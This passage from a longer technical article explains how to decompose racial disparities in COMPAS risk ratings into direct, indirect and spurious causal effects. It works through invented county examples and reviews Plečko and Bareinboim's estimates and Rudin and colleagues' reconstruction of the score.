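The spurious effect is the remaining part of the disparity. It compares the actual black defendants with white defendants whose race has been set to black along every path. Race has the same value in both groups, so any difference must come from characteristics that race did not influence, which in this county means age.

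Spurious effect = P(Y = 1 | x1) − P(Y(x1) = 1 | x0) = 0.47 − 0.43 = 0.04

| Group | Race in the rating | Many priors | Young | High-risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | White | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| After the direct switch | Black | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| After the record switch | Black | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Black defendants | Black | 50% | 60% | 47% |

The parts add up to the disparity in any model, because each comparison starts where the previous one ended and the intermediate rates cancel.

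Parts with opposite signs can also cancel out, leaving no overall disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires accountants by their score on a test. At any age, women do better than men, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger. The women's better performance adds 14 points to their hiring rate and their lower age takes 14 away, so the company hires men and women at the same rate.

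### The signs in the published formula

In their 2022 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim write the sum with minus signs:

disparity = DE(x0 → x1) − IE(x1 → x0) − SE(x1 → x0)

They measure the indirect and spurious effects in the reverse direction, from black to white. In the invented county, the reversed indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.43 = −0.08 and the reversed spurious effect is 0.43 − 0.47 = −0.04. Subtracting both from the direct effect of 5 points gives 5 − (−8) − (−4) = 17 points, as before. Berarducci and colleagues use the same convention for the indirect effect in FairMind.

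The convention follows a theorem in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first published in 2001. Pearl showed that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the opposite change. Plečko and Bareinboim reverse the indirect effect instead of the direct one.

The sign of the spurious effect varies across their materials. A slide from their lectures has a plus before it, and a table of formulas in the 2022 paper gives it the opposite sign from the paper's definition. The simplest safeguard is to check that the parts add up to the raw disparity. The 2018 paper called these parts counterfactual effects, often shortened to Ctf-DE, Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE, while the 2022 paper mostly calls them x-specific effects.

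### From counterfactuals to data

Only the first and last rows of the table of switches describe real people. To fill in the middle rows from data, an analyst needs the assumptions of the standard fairness model. Take the rate after the direct switch, P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = 1 | x0):

1. Divide the white defendants by age. The share at each age is P(z | x0). This is ordinary arithmetic and requires no causal assumption.
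2. Divide each age group by record. For white defendants, W(x0) is simply the record they have, so the shares are P(w | x0, z). This uses consistency, the assumption that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.
3. Assume that, among white defendants of the same age, a person's actual record is unrelated to the rating that person would get if black with some given record. This holds if no hidden cause affects both record and rating. An unrecorded addiction that affected both would break it.
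4. Assume that white and black defendants of the same age would get high-risk ratings equally often if the rating responded to all of them as black and all had the same record. This holds if adjusting for age closes every back-door path between race and the rating. The analyst can then use black defendants to learn how the rating would respond to white ones.
5. Look up how often black defendants of each age and record actually get a high-risk rating, P(y | x1, z, w), where y is short for Y = 1. This relies again on consistency and on the absence of hidden causes shared by record and rating.

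Putting the steps together and subtracting the actual rate for white defendants gives

Direct effect = Σ_z,w [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)] × P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x0)

The sum runs over all combinations of age and record. In the invented county there are four:

| | Share of white defendants | High-risk rating, white | High-risk rating, black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, many priors | 12% | 70% | 75% |
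| Young, few priors | 28% | 30% | 35% |
| Older, many priors | 18% | 50% | 55% |
| Older, few priors | 42% | 10% | 15% |

Averaging the last column with the white defendants' shares as weights gives 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.35 + 0.18 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.35. The same average for white defendants is 0.30, so the direct effect is the difference, 5 points.

The indirect effect requires one more assumption, that no hidden cause links race and record among people of the same age. The records of black defendants then show what records white defendants of that age would have had if black:

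Indirect effect = Σ_z,w P(y | x1, z, w) × [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] × P(z | x0)

Spurious effect = Σ_z P(y | x1, z) × [P(z | x1) − P(z | x0)]

In the county, a long record adds 40 percentage points and is 20 percentage points more common among black defendants, so the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Youth adds 20 percentage points and is also 20 percentage points more common among black defendants, so the spurious effect is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

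The formulas also require comparable people in both groups, a condition called positivity. If the data contained no older black defendants with many priors, the third row of the last column would be empty, and the analyst would have to guess its value from the other rows.

### Interactions and the order of the switches

So far a long record has had the same effect on everyone's rating. Suppose instead that it counts for more when the defendant is black:

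P(high risk) = 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.2 × young + 0.4 × priors + 0.1 × X × priors

The last term is an interaction. It leaves the white rate at 30 percent but raises the black rate to 52 percent, so the disparity is now 22 points. The split of this disparity depends on the order in which the analyst makes the switches.

If the direct switch comes first, 30 percent of the defendants have long records at that point, so the direct effect is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.08. After the switch, a long record adds 50 points instead of 40, so making long records more common adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

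If the record switch comes first, a long record still adds only 40 points, so the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Half of the defendants have long records when the direct switch happens, so the direct effect is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switch first | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Record switch first | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 9 | 9 | 4 |

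Two points move from one column to the other. They exist only because black defendants more often have long records and a long record also counts against them more, so removing either cause would remove these points. If the county either eliminated race's direct influence on the rating or equalised the records, the gap would shrink by 10 points. Doing both would shrink it by 18 points, not 20, because the same two points are included in each 10.

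Measuring both effects from the white defendants' starting point makes each 8 points, and their sum of 16 still does not match race's total effect of 18. For the two effects to add up to the total, one has to start where the other ends, which is why the published formula pairs a direct effect in one direction with an indirect effect in the other.

That formula makes the direct switch first, so it gives 8 points to the direct effect and 10 to the indirect effect. One way to avoid favouring either order is to average the two, which gives 9 points to each path. The general version of this idea is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the "players" are the K switches. Let v(C) be the rate of high-risk ratings after the switches in some set C. The share of switch k is

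φ_k = Σ_C [|C|! × (K − |C| − 1)! / K!] × [v(C and k) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C that does not contain k, and |C| is the number of switches in C. The factor in front is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the switches in C come before k. For race's direct influence, the other switches are the record and age:

| Switches already made | Fraction of orders | Points added by the direct switch |
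|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 8 |
| Record | 1/6 | 10 |
| Age | 1/6 | 8 |
| Record and age | 1/3 | 10 |

The weighted average is again 9. Age makes no difference to it because youth has the same effect on black and white defendants' ratings. If youth had a larger effect among black defendants, the spurious effect would depend on the order too.

The number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each added switch. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses Shapley averages to divide a treatment's effect among the events that follow it. Its analysis of the LEADER clinical trial has seven switches, which requires evaluating 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

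Averaging the effects makes the parts add up and avoids using either group as the sole starting point. But no single change to the county would produce the averaged figures of 9 and 9, which come from choosing to split the two shared points equally. Someone who wants to know what a particular reform would achieve needs the figure for that reform.

The alternative is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes a method by VanderWeele that divides a total effect into four parts. If few priors is the reference level, race's total effect of 18 points in the county divides as follows:

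| Part | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 5 | Race's direct influence on people with few priors |
| Reference interaction | 3 | The extra cost of the long records that white defendants already have |
| Mediated interaction | 2 | The extra cost of the additional long records |
| Pure indirect effect | 8 | The ordinary cost of the additional long records |

The 2 disputed points now have their own row. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) extends the approach to the whole disparity, with separate terms for interactions involving the spurious path.

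Many studies simply choose an order, and the choice can matter more than it appears to. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model with two mediators and a decomposition that switches paths off in a fixed sequence. The direct effect in that decomposition contains no interaction terms, because the effects through the mediators include them all. A reader who assumed that the direct effect captured all of race's influence on how the outcome responds to people's characteristics would miss those terms.

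### Natural and controlled effects

The direct effects above are natural direct effects, because each person keeps the record they would naturally have had under one value of race. A controlled direct effect is the effect of race when everyone has the same record. In the county with the interaction, the controlled direct effect is 5 points if everyone has few priors and 15 points if everyone has many.

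The natural effect is a weighted average of these two figures. It is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 points with the white defendants' own records, and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 points with the records they would have if black. Without the interaction, the controlled effect would be 5 points at either level, and the natural effect would also be 5 points.

Pearl calls the controlled direct effect prescriptive and the natural direct effect descriptive. A controlled effect measures what would happen under a fixed policy, such as the gap that would remain if the tool treated every record as short. But there is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the record blocks any influence of race through it. Dividing a disparity into direct and indirect parts therefore requires natural effects or something like them.

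The names for these effects can mislead. *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables* (2016) notes that Robins and Greenland called the natural direct effect "pure", while Hafeman and Schwartz called the matching indirect effect "total". In the county with the interaction, the "pure" direct effect is 8 points and the "total" indirect effect is 10. "Total" here means that the indirect effect includes the mediated interaction, not that it covers every path.

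Natural effects have a price. Y(x1, W(x0)) combines a rating from a world where the person is black with a record from a world where the same person is white, and no experiment could show both. Step 3 of the derivation therefore rests on what statisticians call a cross-world assumption. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022), Pearl's version of this assumption rules out two kinds of variable:

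- an unmeasured variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome
- an intermediate confounder, which the attribute influences and which affects both the mediator and the outcome

Employment could be an intermediate confounder in the county. Race may influence a person's chances of work, and being out of work may both lead to arrests and raise the risk rating. An analyst with employment data can add employment to W, but the indirect effect will cover employment and prior offences together. Isolating the effect through prior offences alone requires further assumptions.

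Interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption. The analyst draws a record at random from those of a chosen group, such as white defendants of the same age, instead of asking what record each person would have had. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* defines the reduction in a disparity this way and does not estimate the effect of race itself. This approach resembles VanderWeele and Robinson's idea of equalising a mediator between racial groups. Unmeasured common causes of the mediator and the outcome remain a problem, because the analyst cannot learn from random draws how a changed record would affect the rating.

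The approach can also handle several mediators without assuming their causal order or how they influence one another. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) uses such a decomposition, by Vansteelandt and Daniel, to study the gender pay gap in western Germany. The decomposition includes an extra term for the dependence between mediators, so the effects through the separate mediators do not add up to the whole indirect effect. In the invented county, which has a single mediator and no hidden causes, natural and interventional effects are the same.

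### Groups and individuals

The size of an effect also depends on which group it is averaged over. The direct effect defined above is averaged over white defendants. If race's direct effect were 10 points for young defendants and zero for older ones, the average would be 4 points among white defendants, 40 percent of whom are young, and 6 points among black defendants, 60 percent of whom are young.

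Another version of the decomposition averages over all defendants. Suppose the county has equal numbers of black and white defendants, so half of all defendants are young. Without the interaction, 45 percent of all defendants would get a high-risk rating if all were black, and 32 percent if all were white. The total effect is therefore 13 points, of which 5 are direct and 8 indirect. The spurious part is 4 points, because the actual rate for black defendants is 2 points above 45 percent and the rate for white defendants is 2 points below 32 percent. The two versions agree here only because nothing in the model interacts with age.

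Broad averages can hide discrimination completely. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, but 20 points more likely to hire an older woman than an older man. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect in the whole population is zero. Among women it is a little under 4 points, because the women who apply are slightly younger than the men. The 20-point differences appear only when the effect is calculated separately by age.

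No spurious effect remains within an age group. Even a complete diagram is generally not enough to calculate effects for individuals or for groups defined by a mediator or the outcome.

The reason is that data on separate groups do not show how a person's outcomes in two different worlds go together. Consider a white defendant in the invented county who has few priors. Would this person have had many if black? We know that 30 percent of white defendants have long records and that 50 percent would if they were black. Two extreme models both fit these figures:

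- Everyone with a long record as a white person would also have one as a black person. The extra 20 percent must then come from the 70 percent with few priors, so the chance for this defendant is 20/70, or 29 percent.
- Nobody with a long record as a white person would have one as a black person. The whole 50 percent must then come from those with few priors, and the chance is 50/70, or 71 percent.

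Without the interaction, this defendant's chance of a high-risk rating would have been 16 points higher in the first model and 34 points higher in the second. No amount of data could show which figure is right, because nobody can observe the same person's record both as a white person and as a black person. The group averages are the same in both models, so the direct, indirect and spurious effects are still 5, 8 and 4 points.

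Plečko and Bareinboim construct a similar pair of models for salaries. Women perform one unit better at work on average, and the company pays men one unit more for the same performance. In one model, a woman who performs above the average for women would, as a man, perform above the average for men by the same amount. Changing anyone's gender would then leave their salary the same. In the other model, she would perform below the average for men by that amount and earn less than she does as a woman. The two models have the same diagram and produce the same data.

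An additional assumption can narrow the range. If being black never gives anyone a shorter record, the first extreme model is correct and the answer is 29 percent. The earlier calculation for the black defendant with a score of 8 relied on knowing the full structural equations, which real data never provide. Fairness criteria that compare a person with a counterfactual version of themselves have the same problem.

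### Estimation and confidence intervals

With two yes-or-no variables and plenty of defendants, an analyst can count the people with each combination of values and put the shares into the formulas. Real data sets have ages in years and long lists of mediators, so most combinations have few people or none. Analysts then use fitted statistical models instead of counts.

One way to estimate the rate after the direct switch is to reweight the black defendants so that their mix of ages and records matches that of the white defendants. In the invented county, young people with many priors make up 12 percent of white and 30 percent of black defendants, so each black defendant in this group gets a weight of 12/30 = 0.4. Older people with few priors make up 42 and 20 percent, which gives a weight of 2.1. The weighted rate of high-risk ratings among black defendants is 35 percent, the same as before.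 If some weights are very large, a few unusual people may be determining the result.

Weighting fails if the model for the weights is wrong, and predicting the rating from race, age and record fails if the prediction model is wrong. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods by using the weights to correct the prediction's average error. For a simple counterfactual such as Y(x1), the estimate approaches the right value in large samples if either model is correct. A nested counterfactual needs three models, and a similar estimator still works if one of them is wrong.

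Plečko and Bareinboim's software, an R package called faircause, adds a technique known as double machine learning:

1. Divide the data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit the models to the others.
3. Use those models to calculate a corrected prediction for each person in the part set aside.
4. Repeat for every part and average the results.

The models make predictions only for people whose data were not used to fit them, so flexible machine-learning methods are less likely to bias the estimate by overfitting.

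The spread of the individual values around their average gives a standard error, and the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors is a 95 percent confidence interval. The bootstrap also gives an interval, by repeating the whole analysis on many random resamples of the defendants. With 1,000 defendants in each racial group, the interval for the 5-point direct effect in the invented county would run from about 1 to 9 points, and with 4,000 in each group, from about 3 to 7. These intervals account only for sampling error, so if a hidden cause of both records and ratings had biased the estimate, a larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

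## Where the racial gap in COMPAS scores comes from

In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim applied this kind of decomposition to the Broward data, comparing white defendants with all other defendants. Their confounders were age and sex, and their mediators were the three juvenile counts, prior offences and charge degree. They decomposed the gaps in recorded recidivism, in high-risk ratings, and in high-risk ratings among people with no recorded recidivism. According to their software page, the 2024 version of *Causal Fairness Analysis* also includes the comparison of recidivism with ratings as an example.

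| | Recorded recidivism | High-risk rating | High-risk rating, no recorded recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 39.4% | 34.8% | 23.5% |
| All other defendants | 48.0% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Gap in points | 8.6 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Direct effect | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 6.8 ± 2 |
| Indirect effect | 4 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 5 ± 1.3 |
| Spurious effect | 3 ± 1.4 | 3 ± 1.5 | 3 ± 2 |

The percentages for white defendants match ProPublica's for scores of 5 or more, so "high risk" here seems to include medium scores. The gap in ratings is 17 points, smaller than the 24 points between black and white defendants in ProPublica's counts, because the group compared with white defendants includes Hispanic, Asian and other defendants as well as black defendants. Taken together, the defendants who were neither black nor white must have received high-risk ratings less often than black defendants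 did.

In these estimates, race has no clear direct effect on recorded recidivism, because the margin of error around the 1.5-point estimate includes zero. Race does have a direct effect on the COMPAS rating, and this effect accounts for about a third of the racial gap in ratings overall and almost half of the gap among people with no new arrest. That second gap is the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica made famous, measured for a broader group.

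### How precise the estimates are

The three printed parts of the rating gap sum to 16 points instead of 17. The parts in the last column sum to 14.8 points, close to the 15 that Plečko and Bareinboim get by subtracting rounded percentages. The unrounded gap is 14.2 points.

Other runs on the same data also gave somewhat different results for recorded recidivism. In their 2022 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim put the indirect effect at 5.3 ± 0.4 points and the spurious effect at 4.3 ± 0.9. *COMPAS*, a tutorial for their software, gives 5.7 ± 0.5 and 4.0 ± 0.9. The tutorial's interval for the indirect effect starts at 5.2, so it doesn't overlap with the one in the table above, which ends at 4.8.

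One possible reason is that these two runs averaged the indirect effect over non-white defendants, as their notation indicates, instead of white ones. The order of the switches could also be the reason, since the 2022 paper recommends averaging the direct and indirect effects over both orders. Choices of method can change an estimate by more than its reported margin, so differences of a point or two between columns mean little.

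The white recidivism rate of 39 percent instead of 30 also shows that Plečko and Bareinboim used the file with the two-year cutoff error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* describes. The extra recidivists in that file affect the first two decompositions but not the third, which leaves out everyone with a new arrest.

### The argument from comparing scores with recidivism

Plečko and Bareinboim rely mainly on the contrast between the first two columns to argue that the score discriminates by race itself. They reason that if race has no direct effect on who reoffends but does affect who gets a high-risk rating, the tool must have introduced the effect.

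Testing whether the direct effects in the two columns differ requires a margin of error for the difference itself, because one effect can be statistically significant and the other not even when the true effects are equal. The two estimates are 4 points apart, and if their errors were independent, the margin for that difference would be √(1.75² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

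A gap in ratings can't be compared directly with a gap in outcomes, because the two are on different scales. Suppose everyone in one group has a 48 percent chance of a new arrest and everyone in another has a 52 percent chance. A tool that estimated these risks perfectly and flagged everyone above 50 percent would flag nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. The gap in risk would be 4 percentage points and the gap in ratings 100, even though the tool added no racial influence of its own.

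Something similar, though much milder, may have happened in Broward. The whole gap and the indirect effect are both about twice as large for ratings as for recidivism. If the direct effect doubled too, its 5.5 points in ratings would correspond to 2.75 points in recidivism, which is within the margin of error around the estimate of 1.5. The spurious effect did not grow, so the direct effect did not necessarily double, but the data do not rule out that the score magnified a direct effect already present in recorded recidivism.

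Selecting people with no new arrest also weakens the third decomposition. Whether someone is arrested again depends on race, through policing, and on circumstances such as unemployment that may also affect the score. Recorded recidivism is therefore a collider, and selecting on it can create an association between race and those circumstances. Some of the 6.8 points may come from this association.

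### What the direct effect contains

Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the 5.5 points must come through inputs that are missing from the data or measured badly in it.

The invented county above shows how this works. There, the chance of a high-risk rating included the term 0.05X, which gave race a direct effect of 5 points. Suppose the county's tool in fact ignores race but asks about employment:

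P(high risk) = 0.04 + 0.2 × young + 0.4 × priors + 0.2 × unemployed

Let 30 percent of white and 55 percent of black defendants be unemployed, whatever their age or record. Unemployment then adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the gap. Every figure involving race, age, record and rating is the same as before, so an analyst without employment data would again find a direct effect of 5 points. An analyst with those data, who treated employment as a mediator, would find these effects instead:

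| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without employment data | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| With employment data | 0 | 13 | 4 |

The total effect of race is 13 points whether or not the analysis includes every mediator. Leaving one out only moves part of this total from "indirect" to "direct", as long as no hidden common causes distort the estimates.

In the Broward estimates, the direct and indirect effects of race add up to a total effect of 13 points on the rating and 5.5 points on recorded recidivism. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram, these totals are more reliable than their division into direct and indirect effects.

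### Which inputs are public

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to infer the COMPAS formula from ProPublica's data and probation records from the Broward clerk's office. According to the company's guide for practitioners, each score combines the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, which are scores for groups of related questions. Rudin and colleagues counted how many of the underlying questions they could answer from these records.

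| Subscale | Used in | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | Recidivism score | 4 of 4 |
| Vocational and educational | Both scores | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | Recidivism score | 0 of 10 |
| History of violence | Violence score | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence score | 3 of 5 |

The recidivism score uses 26 items besides the two ages, which is consistent with equivant's statement that most of the 137 items are not used in the risk score. Of those 26 items, 22 are missing. One question on the wider questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status, and expected the vocational and substance-abuse subscales to be strongly correlated with race.

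Plečko and Bareinboim's mediators match the formula even less closely. They omit age at first arrest, which race could influence if police stop black teenagers more often. The juvenile counts probably capture some of this, but not all. They also include the degree of the current charge, which is not an input to the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in an earlier version of the reconstruction, note that neither score takes the current charges into account. If charge degree helps predict the score, it must be because it is associated with things the formula uses.

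### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues object that regressing the score on age and the other available variables misestimates the effect of age when important inputs are missing from the data. If younger defendants are more often out of work, for example, a regression without employment data will attribute part of the effect of unemployment to age.

They tried to get round this by looking only at the lowest scores. They worked with the raw score, which the company later converts to the scale from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Their reasoning was as follows:

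1. Apart from the two ages, every input can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.
2. Some defendants are on their first arrest and have the lowest possible value on every subscale. Only age contributes to their scores.
3. These defendants should therefore have the lowest raw score for their age.
4. The lowest scores, plotted against age, should trace the effect of age. If the guide's formula is right, they should form a straight line.

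The lower edge was curved, and Rudin and colleagues approximated it with three line segments fitted to data from 100 people with no known criminal history. They removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong.

| Age | Contribution to the raw score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

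Going from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while going from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21.

The reconstruction depends on step 2, which nobody can check for the subscales without data. If hardly any 19-year-olds gave the best possible answers about work and schooling, the lowest scores at that age would be too high, and the curve would look steeper than it is. Rudin and colleagues found suitable people at most ages on the subscales they could check, and thought the same was probably true of the others.

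The company replied in a commentary by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza said that the equation in the guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the formula does transform age, as they had conjectured. The reply makes a curved relationship between age and the score more plausible, but it does not confirm the specific curve they drew.

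### Does race help predict the score?

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder. The four criminal involvement items predicted it surprisingly poorly, so the researchers concluded that the recidivism score depends only weakly on criminal history. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship and thought cleaner records might reveal the rest of it.

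To test whether race helps predict COMPAS scores, they fitted four kinds of model with and without race as an input. The table shows each model's typical error for the recidivism score, in raw-score points.

| Model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

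Adding race reduces the error by only 2 or 3 percent. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. They also argued that an accurate model that includes race is little evidence of such dependence when a model without race is almost as accurate.

This seems to contradict Plečko and Bareinboim's direct effect, but a gap between groups can be important even if it hardly helps to predict individual scores. Take two equally large groups whose average scores differ by some amount, g, after the other variables have been taken into account. A model that ignores race will be wrong about each group's average by g/2. For the linear model, that gives

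0.573² = 0.562² + (g/2)²

so g is about 0.22 points. If the groups were unequal in size, the gap would have to be larger. According to the age curve, 0.22 points is the difference that four years of age make to a defendant in their twenties. Individual scores vary so much for other reasons that a gap of this size barely affects the overall error, but it could still move many people across the boundary between a 4 and a 5.

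This calculation is rough because the models may have used more than two racial categories, but it shows that both studies can be right about their data. The group difference that remains in the reconstruction is what we would expect if answers about work, education and drugs affect the score and differ by race.

Some of the difference could also come from criminal history that the available items measure badly. Rudin and colleagues mention that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for the ones that rely most and least on race. This describes the uncertainty better than picking a single model does, but it cannot supply the missing answers.

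### The objection to ProPublica's regression

The reconstruction challenged ProPublica, whose regression had found black defendants 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. ProPublica cited this regression in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* when the company accused it of ignoring differences in base rates.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Rudin and colleagues objected that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. In the 2020 version, they wrote instead that ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age groups and treated everyone in a group alike. The later description is the one to use, but the objection is much the same, because a few broad groups also approximate the curve poorly.

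If the black defendants in a group covering ages 25 to 45 are 32 and the white defendants are 35, the black defendants' raw score would be about 0.14 points higher based on the age curve. A regression that uses age group instead of exact age doesn't adjust for this difference, so its coefficient for race may include the 0.14 points. Black defendants in Broward tend to be younger, so ProPublica's 45 percent may be too high.

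The true figure may still not be zero. Poor treatment of age is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of roughly 0.22 points. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve before fitting the models that produced this estimate, and the models also included current age and age at first arrest as predictors.

Jackson and Mendoza raised a related problem with another test. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without current age to show that the age curve captured all of current age's effect, and found almost the same accuracy. But both sets of models included age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age, so leaving out current age may not have removed much information. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one.

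### Which objection applies to the decomposition

The objection about age applies only weakly to Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis. Their formulas compare defendants of the same age and do not assume a particular shape for the effect of age. Their code also uses age in years instead of broad groups, and the double machine learning in the faircause package can fit a curve without the analyst specifying its shape. Flexible models still make errors, especially at ages with few defendants, but nothing in the reconstruction suggests that these errors could produce a direct effect of 5.5 points.

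The objection about missing inputs is much more serious. Rudin and colleagues make it against several earlier attempts to explain COMPAS scores with ProPublica's variables, and it applies equally here. A more flexible estimator or a larger sample cannot help, because the analysis can adjust only for variables in the file.

This objection undermines the interpretation of the direct effect. An effect of 5.5 points relative to five recorded mediators does not show that the score responds to race itself rather than to features related to race, because the program could produce this effect only through such features. Whether using those features is unlawful or unfair discrimination is a separate question.

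The missing inputs also cast doubt on the indirect effect of 7.5 points. If the formula depends only weakly on criminal history, it is odd that the recorded offences and charge account for the largest share of the gap. This may be because people with long records also tend to give higher-risk answers about work and drugs. Without those answers, a statistical model will attribute some of their effect to prior offences and overstate how much the offences themselves matter.

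If defendants in the invented county with many prior offences were also more often unemployed, prior offences would appear to add more than 40 percentage points to the chance of a high-risk rating. The right correction depends on whether their records made it harder to find work or something else led to both the offences and the unemployment, and the data on race, record and rating cannot show which.

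### What the full input data would settle

The company could resolve much of this by releasing the answers behind each Broward score, with names removed. Those answers would matter even more than the weights. A computer program calculates the score, so people with identical answers should get identical scores. An analyst with several thousand complete cases could therefore probably work out the formula.

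An analyst would first check whether the inputs fully account for the scores. If defendants with the same inputs had different scores and the difference followed race, the tool would have to be using information the company had not disclosed or calculating the scores incorrectly. If they had the same scores, race would have no direct effect given all the inputs, and the claim that COMPAS discriminates by race itself would be wrong.

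The next step would be to divide the former direct effect among the inputs. Most of the 5.5 points might come from the vocational and educational items, the substance-abuse items, or age at first arrest. The data would also show how far prior offences had served as a proxy for other answers. People who object to scoring defendants on their job prospects, but not on their arrests, would then know how much of the gap comes from the items they object to.

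The release would have to contain the values that staff entered, because court records may not match them. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant who had the lowest possible violence score despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including one for attempted robbery with a deadly weapon. They could not tell whether this was a mistake. They also describe a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form and could not show that the error had changed his score.

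According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses the tools has full access to the risk variables and the scoring process. If so, a county could run this analysis on its own defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that the people being scored do not have the same access. In Wisconsin, for example, a presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn that the company has kept secret how it weights the factors. Rudin and colleagues also say that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which they welcomed as a big change.

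Even with complete inputs, we could not tell why the answers differ by race. A defendant may be unemployed because employers discriminate, because an earlier arrest deterred employers, or because the defendant grew up in a poor family. The first two could be effects of race. The third could reflect a spurious association between race and unemployment if the family was poor before the defendant was born. Part of what is now counted as the effect of race would then be spurious.

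## Hidden common causes and uncertain diagrams

Leaving a mediator such as employment out of the data only moves part of race's estimated effect from "indirect" to "direct". The estimated total effect can change, however, if the data leave out something that is associated with race but not influenced by it, such as a family's poverty before a child was born.

In the invented county, an analyst with data on race, age, record and rating found a direct effect of 5 points, an indirect effect of 8 and a spurious effect of 4. Suppose the version of the county's tool that ignores race adds 20 points for being born in a poor neighbourhood instead of for being unemployed.

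If 30 percent of white and 55 percent of black defendants come from such neighbourhoods, regardless of age or record, every figure in the analyst's data stays the same. But a baby's race does not determine where the family lives, so the 5 points are spurious. A second hidden factor, such as how heavily police patrolled the neighbourhood, could explain the difference in records in the same way.

| Hidden factors associated with race | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
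|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| One that affects the rating | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| One that affects the record | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 17 |

All four models fit the data equally well, so even ten million cases would not show whether race adds 13 points to the rating or nothing. Hidden factors can also mask an effect. If one raised white defendants' ratings, the direct effect of race would look too small.

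### Ranges in place of numbers

When the data and assumptions do not determine an effect, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest values they allow. This is called partial identification.

In the county, 30 percent of white defendants get high-risk ratings. The total effect of race on these defendants is the rate they would have if black minus this 30 percent. Nobody has observed that hypothetical rate. Without assumptions about hidden factors, it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the effect lies between −30 and 70 percentage points.

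Two assumptions narrow the range considerably:

1. Being black never turns a high-risk rating into a low one. The unobserved rate is then at least 30 percent.
2. White defendants, had they been black, would get high-risk ratings no more often than the actual black defendants do. The unobserved rate is then at most 47 percent.

Together these assumptions put the effect between 0 and 17 points. The first alone puts it between 0 and 70. A larger sample would make the two ends of the range more precise but would not bring them closer together.

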